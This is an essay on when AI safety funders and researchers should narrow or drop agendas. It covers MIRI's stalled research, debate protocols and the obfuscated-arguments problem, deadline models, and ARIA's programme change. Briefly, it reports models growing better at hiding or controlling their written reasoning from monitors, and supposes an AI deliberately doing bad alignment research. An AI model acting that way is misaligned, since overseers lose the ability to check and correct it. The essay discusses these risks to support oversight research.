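The software trouble of 2018 suggests a problem with execution. So does MIRI's experience in 2020, when much of the research staff moved to quieter places during the pandemic. MIRI found that people there got feedback faster, ran more experiments on questions that mattered to their plans, and changed course more often. It said the biggest of these changes was the retreat from the 2017 directions. If faster feedback led to that decision, the team could probably have made it sooner by working that way from the start, though better experiments might not have saved the project.

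Progress may have stalled because the domain is hard. Soares had noted in 2019 that work of this kind can go years between sizeable results. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory at the end of 2020. When people lose hope in a project but still half believe its theory, that looks more like evidence about the pace of the work than a refutation of the theory.

Feeling less confused was a poor guide to whether the team was making progress, because people working from a mistaken theory can also simplify their frameworks, find unexpected connections and feel each week that things are getting clearer. The team needed a clearly defined milestone to tell the difference. In 2018 MIRI wrote that many of its staff had models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but it did not list those feats.

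### How secrecy limited the diagnosis

That list was one of many things MIRI kept to itself. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI feared that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. It also thought that explaining half-formed ideas took time away from improving them, and its researchers reported thinking more freely in meetings they knew would stay private.

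MIRI said openly that it expected its silence to reduce scientific feedback from outside, make recruiting harder, and leave donors unable to tell whether the work deserved support. A long-time donor who reviewed AI safety organisations every year stopped giving in 2019 for the last of these reasons. The donor pointed out that the silence could also mean that MIRI had failed to produce anything worth publishing, or that its researchers enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets.

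A supporter of MIRI replied that few outsiders had checked its work even when it published freely. Those who did, including Paul Christiano, mostly said they could not see why it would succeed, rather than showing that it would fail. This is a fair point, and secrecy may have prevented less criticism than one would think. But the same supporter worried about relying so heavily on MIRI's yearly reports, since without them outsiders might learn only years later that the staff had lost faith. To MIRI's credit, it did admit disappointment in those reports before the project ended.

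Secrecy then made the failure harder to diagnose. The 2020 statement describes the project only in general terms and omits what the researchers built, what it failed to do and what the theory claimed. Other groups couldn't test whether execution was the problem by trying the same plan with better engineers, nor could they look for a flaw in the theory. After three years of work by a well-funded team, the rest of the field had therefore learned very little about which paths to avoid.

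An organisation with good reasons for secrecy can still get an outside diagnosis by showing the work to a few reviewers who agree to keep the details private. It can then publish only their opinion of what went wrong. Once it has given up on an idea, it can also reconsider whether the idea is too dangerous to describe.

### What continued, and what MIRI does now

In the 2020 announcement, MIRI was scaling back only the research directions it had described in 2018. Some readers thought it was also giving up agent foundations, and an employee had to explain that this work was continuing. Scott Garrabrant was developing Cartesian frames, a way to model agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis under consideration.

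In 2021 and 2022 MIRI gave small-scale support to agent foundations and to attempts to rescue the 2017 work, while its leaders looked for something better but did not find it. A colleague explained in 2022 that Soares and Yudkowsky thought MIRI's research was producing results too slowly to matter.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and set out the new one in January 2024. It planned to put policy and communications ahead of research, and to try to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It thought the whole alignment field was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. The agent foundations team left in June 2024.

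By the end of 2025, MIRI's main effort was a campaign around Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI had about seven people working on communications and a separate team drafting an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. It still supported a small amount of technical alignment research and planned to expand its public work in 2026. This later history explains little of what went wrong between 2017 and 2020, because the reasons MIRI gave in 2024 applied to everybody's alignment research.

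Around the same time, a MIRI staff member was asked by a prospective donor which past projects had failed justifiably. The staff member named an ambitious research push, dating it to 2020 and 2021, and said it had produced essentially nothing but was still "absolutely the right bet" because the idea was speculative and might have been amazing. Given those dates, this may be the end of the 2017 work or what came just after it.

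The defence is reasonable in principle, because even a good long shot will usually fail. But to judge whether this was such a bet, an outsider would need to know what odds MIRI gave the project at the start. The staff member thought MIRI's estimates of its own chances were fairly well calibrated, but gave no figures. The best public evidence is the 2018 announcement, in which MIRI did not expect the research to end soon, and the research lasted two more years.

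### How debate could help a weaker judge

The issue of MIRI's newsletter that reported the retreat also reported a problem in a different agenda, AI safety via debate. In this case, the researchers could identify the problem exactly.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements to a judge. The judge does not need to be able to follow the whole argument for an answer. The opponent picks out the claim most likely to be false, and the two sides argue about that claim alone, narrowing the disagreement until the judge can settle it.

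Suppose an AI has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function's steps, and the opponent disputes one step, which calls a library of existing code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up in a minute without reading the program.

Irving and colleagues backed this idea with a theorem. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody expected this of real systems, but the researchers hoped that clever debaters would come close enough.

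*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. At first, dishonest debaters got away with evasive answers or with ambiguous statements whose meaning they settled later. The researchers changed the rules to fix these faults one at a time. To counter ambiguity, for instance, they let a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which did not know what had been said since. Because they fixed these ordinary faults first, the problem that remained was much less likely to be the result of poor execution.

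### A flaw that neither side can find

The obfuscated arguments problem remained. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know contains an error, though neither can find it.

In a debate over whether 8,051 is prime, the honest debater knows that it is not, because dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by a prime 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1, and it does not. This quick test does not reveal the factors. The dishonest debater replies that 8,051 is prime because no number from 2 to 45 divides it, and no number from 46 to 89 does either. (Higher numbers need no checking, since any number below 8,100 that is not prime has a factor below 90.) One of the two claims must be false, but the honest debater does not know which and has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range in half, and they repeat the process until they reach a single number after about seven rounds. Unless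 the honest debater has guessed correctly every time, that number does not divide 8,051, and the judge sees the dishonest debater proved right.

This number is small enough that the honest debater could try all 88 candidates and find that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Barnes and Christiano's own example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with about 10³⁰⁸ candidates.

The judge cannot solve this by siding with whoever says "there is a mistake in there somewhere", because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct proof. Checking a few steps is unlikely to expose an obfuscated argument, because nearly all of its steps are correct. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw.

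The physics questions worried Barnes and Christiano more than the prime-number case, where the two arguments look so different that they did not expect anyone to be fooled for long. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a flawed argument for every physics question that looked just like an honest one. The debater chooses a relevant sub-claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, assumes it, and repeats. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 1 in 1,024. The debater therefore almost certainly has a false premise to argue from, and the opponent does not know which one it is.

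Honest arguments were fragile too. The researchers mapped two of them as trees of claims, and each tree had around 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw by searching, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can rely only on answers to problems in the complexity class MA, where one side can write out a proof of manageable length and the judge can check it with the help of some random choices. Researchers working on debate had hoped it would handle far more than this. Barnes and Christiano had found no fix, but they had not shown that none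 exists, so their result did not prove that debate must fail.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed which side has to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator only states how probable it thinks each one is. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

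If Alice argues that 8,051 is prime, Bob can now give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor, without knowing where the factor is. Alice can beat him only by showing that one of his probabilities is wrong, and to do that she would have to know where the factor is. Bob therefore wins if neither of them can find the flaw in her argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice wins this game against any Bob if she can break the problem into sub-claims that she can solve and that stably support her conclusion. They also proved that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if she obfuscates, using not much more computing power than she does.

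Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims never make a large difference to the conclusion. This requirement rules out some correct arguments. Suppose that Alice has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, and Bob says that each step is 99% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole proof holds is then below 0.01%. Each of Bob's numbers is only one percentage point too low, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any of them, and she loses even though her proof is correct. According to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the summary that accompanied the paper, the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, people miss some true answers but do not accept more false ones.

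The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of its authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each sub-claim alone. A precise public claim is easier to correct than a sense of steady progress.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but not persuaded that it changed much. In reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement, she wrote that the protocol did not solve her original examples. Anyone could already avoid being fooled by refusing every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was to do so without refusing good arguments that are long and delicate, and the protocol still refuses many of those. Her objection seems right. The paper usefully shows that debate works in theory when narrowed to stable arguments, but it does not achieve the original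 goal.

### Where debate stands in late 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a better protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into sub-claims, but Bob may now object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he can show this, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim to dispute.

Suppose Alice's conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one in four chance of catching an error by checking one of them at random. If she says only 50 papers support it, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let him reject that argument because it is too sensitive to a single error.

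The number 4 in this example is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. In a debate with *d* levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, so 200 repetitions would catch a dishonest Alice about 96% of the time. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take nearly a million checks. Honesty is now the best strategy for both sides on every individual question, whatever the other side does. The 2025 protocol guaranteed Bob's success only on average, and with a strategy that could depend on Alice's.

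Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that uses human judgement only as a black box, by asking questions and receiving answers, needs at least on the order of ρᵈ questions to find a flawed claim. All earlier theoretical work on debate had treated human judgement this way. Anyone who wants debate to handle delicate arguments now has to give up that assumption.

The theory also leaves out a lot. The first researchers to train language models with prover-estimator debate by gradient descent reported a failure, which they traced to specific assumptions of the theory that the training had violated. They did not think more scale alone would fix it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that researchers should focus on learning, instead of asking only which problems a debate could settle in principle. Results with judges are also mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments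 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people's judgements about scientific discoveries improved after they followed a debate. In more than 40 experiments with weaker AI models as judges, the effects ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy.

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute still consider obfuscation unsolved. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, they write that debate needs a solution to obfuscation, good human input, and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies before it could reliably train a system towards the right goals.

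### Why a precise obstacle is better grounds for narrowing

In MIRI's case, the people who knew the project best stopped believing in it, even though they had strong reasons to want it to succeed. That is substantial evidence against continuing that project with that team. It is only weak evidence against the general idea of replacing gradient descent with something more transparent, because the project may have failed because of poor execution. A funder could reasonably have stopped paying for the work in 2020, but could not have told the next applicant with a similar plan what to do differently.

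MIRI also couldn't easily have narrowed the project, because it couldn't tell from the slow progress whether the theory or the implementation was at fault. It should have kept the theory and rewritten the software if the problem was the implementation, but if the theory was flawed, some of the software might have been worth keeping for another purpose. The staff who stayed pursued several different directions.

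In debate, the obstacle shows how to narrow the agenda. Researchers can keep working on arguments that survive small errors and stop trying to invent better rules for delicate ones, at least while they treat the judge as a black box. A protocol would justify widening the agenda again if it used more information about how people judge and could tell a sound delicate argument from an obfuscated one. Outsiders can check all this by reading the proofs.

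A precisely described obstacle may still not matter much in practice. Barnes has suggested that obfuscated arguments may rarely come up, or that honest debaters could usually find a sturdier argument if they tried. Irving thinks that most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to show whether the problem occurs. Before narrowing an agenda because of an obstacle, an assessor should therefore ask whether anyone has encountered it in realistic conditions. Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments in ordinary debates between people, which makes their finding more worrying than a theorem alone would be.

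A team that doesn't know why it has stalled could spend a few weeks trying to find out before making any larger decision. MIRI, for example, could have chosen one self-contained piece of the 2017 work, written down what outside engineers should be able to build from it if the theory was sound, and then given it to them under a promise of confidentiality. If the engineers had succeeded, that would have suggested the problem was MIRI's execution. Another year of the same work would have been much harder to justify if they had failed, though the theory might still have been right.

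## Comparing the agenda with the time left and with AI progress

Even if outside engineers had shown that MIRI's theory was sound, MIRI would still have had to ask whether it could finish the work in time. Its leaders later turned away from slow research for that reason, without claiming it was wrong. A sound agenda can also become pointless because general AI progress will soon produce the same results, or because its designers planned for a world that now seems unlikely.

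### A race against a deadline

Suppose a sound agenda needs 8 years to finish on average, and the dangerous systems it is meant for will arrive in 4 years on average. Nobody knows either date. The simplest model treats both times as exponential, which means that the chance of finishing (or of the systems arriving) in the next month is always the same, however long people have already waited. The rates are 1/8 and 1/4 per year, and the chance that the agenda finishes first is its share of the total:

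(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

If the average deadline shrinks to 2 years, the chance falls to one in five. Doubling the speed of the research, so that it takes 4 years on average, brings the chance back to one in three.

Halving the time left reduces this agenda's chance of success by two-fifths. That is a serious loss, but whether to stop depends on how the alternatives fare. A project that takes six months on average would see its chance fall only from 89% to 80%. With the 4-year deadline, the slow agenda is the better bet if its success would be worth more than about 2.7 times as much as the quick project's. With the 2-year deadline, it would have to be worth more than 4 times as much, and the threshold rises further if we count the other quick projects the team could do afterwards.

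The model tends to overstate the chance that ambitious work will finish in time. It gives an 8-year agenda a 12% chance of finishing in its first year, but most theoretical agendas need several results in sequence. If the 8 years consist of four steps that take 2 years each on average, the chance of completing all four before the 4-year deadline is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. With the 2-year deadline, it is about 6%.

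The model also leaves out anything the team learns along the way, and it counts an unfinished agenda as worthless, though a half-finished one may still produce useful tools. It assumes that the agenda is sound, so an assessor who thinks there is a 50% chance of that should halve every figure. It also assumes that the two times are independent, but the AI progress that brings the deadline closer may also speed up the research.

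Estimates of the deadline change a lot. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the January forecast seems to have been better than Cotra thought in March. A team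 that revised its plans after every new model would probably have overreacted.

Others doubt that we can learn much about real work from such measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed.

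The deadline also depends on what people decide. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In the race model, a slowdown that moves the average deadline from 2 years to 4 helps the agenda exactly as much as doubling the speed of its research. Since nobody can settle the date, an assessor would do better to try several deadlines and see whether the decision changes. If the decision is the same at 2 years and at 10, the assessor can make it without resolving the disagreement about timelines.

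### What Safeguarded AI set out to build

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the clearest public case of a funder changing course because of AI progress. It originally aimed to get useful work out of an AI that nobody trusts. David Dalrymple, its first director, compared such an AI to uranium, which is dangerous by itself but useful inside a well-engineered containment vessel.

For a power grid, the method would work roughly as follows. People describe the grid in a mathematical model and write a specification of what they will accept, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The AI designs a controller and produces a proof that it meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and only a controller that passes leaves the container. The operators then have to trust the model, the specification and the checker,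 but not the AI. If the model leaves out something important about the grid, the proof doesn't guarantee that the controller is safe to use.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas:

- scaffolding, the languages and software for writing the models, specifications and proofs;
- machine learning, which would develop AI systems able to use those tools;
- applications, which would try the method on problems such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

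ARIA planned to give the £18 million for machine learning to a single non-profit with strong governance and security. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA expected general-purpose models to supply the same abilities soon, based on a trend across four or five models. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements were consistent with this.

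Suppose the race model has a third competitor, frontier companies that would produce the same abilities in 2 years on average anyway, while the funded team stays at 8 years and the deadline at 4. The chance that the abilities exist before the deadline is then 67% without the team and 71% with it. The team adds about 5 percentage points, compared with 33 if nobody else were going to do the work, even if its own chance of finishing is unchanged.

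The same progress made the tools more valuable. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that AI agents could produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to check it had not kept up. An earlier American programme had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack, even on a helicopter with people aboard, but the effort of writing proofs rose steeply with the size of the system. AI that can write proofs removes much of that obstacle, provided somebody has built the tools to state and check them. ARIA therefore moved its money from work that AI progress was replacing to the tools that AI-written proofs depend on. Any agenda can be split this way, and the parts may well deserve opposite decisions.

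In early 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in which software controls physical equipment. The aim had been to demonstrate a way of offering powerful AI that was much safer than a general-purpose chat service. In an update on the applications area of Ammann's programme, ARIA explained that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Existing projects would run to completion, but the area would now focus on cybersecurity.

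The programme turned towards society's resilience because hopes of international agreement on gatekeepers had fallen, but that does not explain the £18 million decision. Even if governments had reached such an agreement, there would still have been little reason to pay a team to build abilities that companies were about to supply.

The new plan fits a shorter deadline. Dalrymple had argued that work on information technology gives faster feedback than work on physical systems. Ammann's programme now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break the software. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

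By cancelling, ARIA lost the chance to use the £18 million to develop the abilities it wanted in a non-profit that met its security standards. General-purpose models may have those abilities, but they come from companies that ARIA does not govern, and the new thesis lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The design limits this risk, since a checked proof is equally good whoever wrote it. But people also use AI to help write the models and specifications, and no checker can detect that these describe the wrong thing. The cancellation still looks right, because probably none of the applicants would have won, and letting them finish would have taken more of their time.

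### Dalrymple's change of mind

Later in 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme and began to promote a different approach, training AI systems to become wise. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the tools were still on track to be usable by the end of 2027. But he had stopped assuming that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, citing China's drive to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking technology. He now expects large numbers of both dangerous and well-behaved AIs, and sees formal proofs as a way for the well-behaved ones to trust each other and cooperate in defence.

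His confidence that there will be enough well-behaved models comes largely from his own conversations with them. According to the episode's AI-written introduction, he has privately tested each new model for wisdom since GPT-2 and began to get good answers in 2025. He calls this evidence so empirical that "I can't even transfer the evidence".

That may be a good enough reason for Dalrymple to change his own work, but a funder should have a stronger reason to change a programme, because nobody else can check his. ARIA kept the toolkit's contracts, funding and objectives unchanged when he stepped down, and his new view does not imply that the toolkit had failed.

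### Can AI labour rescue a slow agenda?

An agenda that is too slow for human researchers might be fast enough for people with thousands of AI agents. But AI also speeds up the work that brings the deadline closer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic's internal data. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the figure is right and the average deadline has fallen from 4 years to 2, an alignment agenda has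 to double its speed just to keep the one-in-three chance it had before.

Whether the agenda can do so depends on the kind of work it needs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates vary widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

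Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. They are still much weaker on some of the hard-to-score tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

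The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains this pattern by arguing that a task is easier to automate if people can tell whether the AI did it well, because they can then train on that judgement or improve the system by trial and error. Alignment research that relies on experiments or formal proofs provides a fairly dependable signal. Conceptual research can often be checked only by thinking about it, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good. The field is also young, so it has few good examples to train on.

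How much AI helps an agenda depends on how much of the work is checkable. Suppose an agenda needs 8 years of work, the average deadline is 2 years, and AI makes the checkable part ten times faster. If 6 of the 8 years are checkable, the work shrinks to 2.6 years, and the chance of finishing before the deadline rises from 20% to 43%. If only 2 years are checkable, the work shrinks to 6.2 years, and the chance rises to 24%.

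By this reasoning, AI labour should help ARC's work on random networks a good deal, because anyone can test a new estimator against sampling. It should also help debate, at least where the open question is whether a stated theorem is true. It would have done less for MIRI's 2017 project, whose researchers judged their progress by how confused they felt. It could still help explain why such a project stalled, because a few hundred agents could act as the second team that tries the same plan. A second team used to be too expensive for most agendas. The agents could only fill that role if the first team had written down its plan.

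Carlsmith is more hopeful about conceptual work than this might suggest. He expects automated experiments to produce better ways of checking an AI's reasoning, which people could then use to automate the rest of the research. But he warns that the experiments might come too late to leave time for the conceptual work, and that an AI with goals of its own might deliberately do bad research.

Pausing an agenda until cheaper, better AI can finish it in a year or two makes sense for the checkable parts, because work that takes a person six months today might soon take an agent a week. It makes less sense for the conceptual parts, which somebody has to do first. In the meantime, researchers on a slow agenda may help most by turning its vague questions into precise ones that an AI could work on and whose answers a person or a proof checker could verify. If they try for several months and can't produce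 any, AI labour is unlikely to get the agenda finished soon.

AI labour can also be expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of it a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Few alignment non-profits can spend that much per person. A funder who expects AI to revive an old agenda should budget for this labour, or the agenda may face the shorter deadline without the faster research.

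### Agendas that expire

Some methods work only because of a feature that today's models happen to have. For example, many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or another AI can check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Irving, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a new but fragile opportunity for safety.

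The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tracked whether the opportunity is lasting. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), it interviewed 25 experts on how oversight of AI was likely to change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning reveals.

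If research will become obsolete, that is sometimes a reason to do it quickly. Suppose that a property on which a monitor depends will last 2 more years on average. A team that needs six months to build the monitor has an 80% chance of finishing while the property lasts, and can expect about 1.6 years of use. A team that needs 3 years has a 40% chance and can expect about 0.8 years. The six-month project may be well worth doing even though the monitor will become obsolete. The three-year project needs a better justification, such as teaching people something that will still be true of later models, or finding a way to make developers preserve the property.

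Evidence that one method will stop working can also strengthen the case for another. If people can no longer rely on what models write, tools that examine their internal workings become more valuable, as does a backup like ARC's. An assessor who learns that models are getting harder to monitor should therefore ask which features of current models each agenda relies on, and add those features to the list of load-bearing assumptions with a guess at how long each will last.

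### Leaving because alignment looks easy

MIRI's leaders gave up on technical work because they thought the field would fail. A few researchers have recently left the field because they have become more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The next month, Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports both cases and several replies.

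Garriga-Alonso has two main arguments. He thinks language models now understand human values fairly innately, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Researchers used to worry that an AI trained by trial and error would never absorb those values. He also expects developers to get many chances to correct their mistakes. Each new model costs a great deal to build and is only somewhat better than the last, so he does not think any single one will suddenly be able to take over.

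People who stayed in the field accept much of this but disagree about what happens next. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that basic methods for overseeing AI with other AI have worked better than he expected. But Leike describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman. Greenblatt thinks a lot will start to break once they are. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic likewise considers overseeing systems smarter than people to be the crucial test, which nobody has yet faced.

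The AISI findings make the optimists' second argument weaker than it was when Garriga-Alonso left. Developers can learn only from mistakes they notice, and they will notice fewer if models become harder to monitor. Faster progress also leaves less time to learn between models. Neither point refutes the claim that models have absorbed human values, which may be the more important argument.

Optimism lowers the value of a backup plan. Dalrymple's estimate assumes no further progress in alignment, so if he is right, all future alignment research can reduce the risk of extinction by at most 5 to 8 percentage points. Christiano estimates that ARC might cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, which would be a reduction of 0.4 percentage points if that risk is 20%, but only 0.1 if it is 5%. Given these numbers, a researcher who could do something more useful elsewhere might reasonably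 leave.

Low estimates of the risk are not a reason for the field to stop, however. Transformer points out that even a 5% chance of extinction would exceed some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined. Greenblatt believes that the level of risk depends heavily on how hard people try, so the low estimates may partly assume that others will continue the work. Leike similarly points out that a solvable problem has not necessarily been solved.

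A prominent researcher may leave an agenda for reasons other than its technical merits, though outsiders tend to conclude that the agenda has failed. Garriga-Alonso and MIRI's leaders could have left the same project while agreeing about its technical merits, because Garriga-Alonso thought nobody would need the results and MIRI's leaders thought the results would come too late. Before treating a resignation as evidence against an agenda, a funder should find out what the person believed about the agenda itself.

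## What funding histories show about stopping too late or too early

Outsiders tend to read too much into funding decisions. A cut is weak evidence that research has failed, and a large grant is weak evidence that it is going well, because funders also act on their own needs, budgets and hopes. In each of two American cases from the 1960s, funding dwindled for a line of research whose goal other people later reached on an enormous scale.

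### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By 1964 the US government had paid for about ten years of research on machine translation, mainly from Russian. The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted advice on what to do next, so the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC considered two reasons to fund such work: it might be good science, or it might soon make translation cheaper or better. The committee decided that the agencies had funded the research mostly for the second reason, and judged it on that basis.

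It found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Machine translations were also poor. In a test with physics papers, readers of unedited machine translations were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing recovered more than half of the lost comprehension in physics but almost none in the earth sciences. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words and took 109 days on average, while outside contractors charged $33.

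The historian John Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, accepts that the translations were poor and the return on the money low, but finds flaws in the report's argument. The report put ten years of spending at $20 million, but American research on machine translation probably cost $12–13 million. It compared the systems' output on ordinary scientific text with a 1954 demonstration built to translate a few chosen sentences. It also ignored every language but Russian and every user outside the US government.

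ALPAC may have overlooked a modest use for the machine translation of its day. It calculated that human translation was cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers, assuming that unedited machine output takes twice as long to read. By the same calculation, machine translation was cheaper for documents with only a few readers. If reading took only 21% longer, as in the physics test, the threshold would rise to about 95 readers, though they would still understand less.

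The committee wanted some of the research to continue. It thought scientists should "press forward undaunted", and Pierce recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. But Hutchins concludes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made interest in the field almost shameful. The report was not the only cause, because Georgetown University's project had received no money since 1963 and three other universities had stopped by 1964. Nelson (1967) counted only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation.

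Some of the old approach survived. One of the systems whose output ALPAC printed was probably a forerunner of Systran, which the US Air Force and later the European Commission used for years. The fluent translation people now get on their phones came from different methods. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers began estimating translation probabilities from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and neural networks took over in the 2010s. Both methods needed far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1966.

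ALPAC was therefore right about the systems it examined and about the near future, but its readers mistook a judgement about one method and one customer for a judgement about the goal of machine translation.

### The perceptron controversy

Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell built perceptrons, early neural networks, with money from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights could do a task, his training rule would find one.

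For some tasks no such weights exist. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The perceptron must answer "no" when both inputs are 0, so t ≥ 0. It must answer "yes" to either input alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so it wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1. Another layer of units solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a dependable way to train more than one layer.

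In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved deeper results of this kind, for example about recognising whether a figure is all in one piece. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the work to networks with more trained layers would be sterile. People later credited or blamed the book for halting neural network research for almost two decades.

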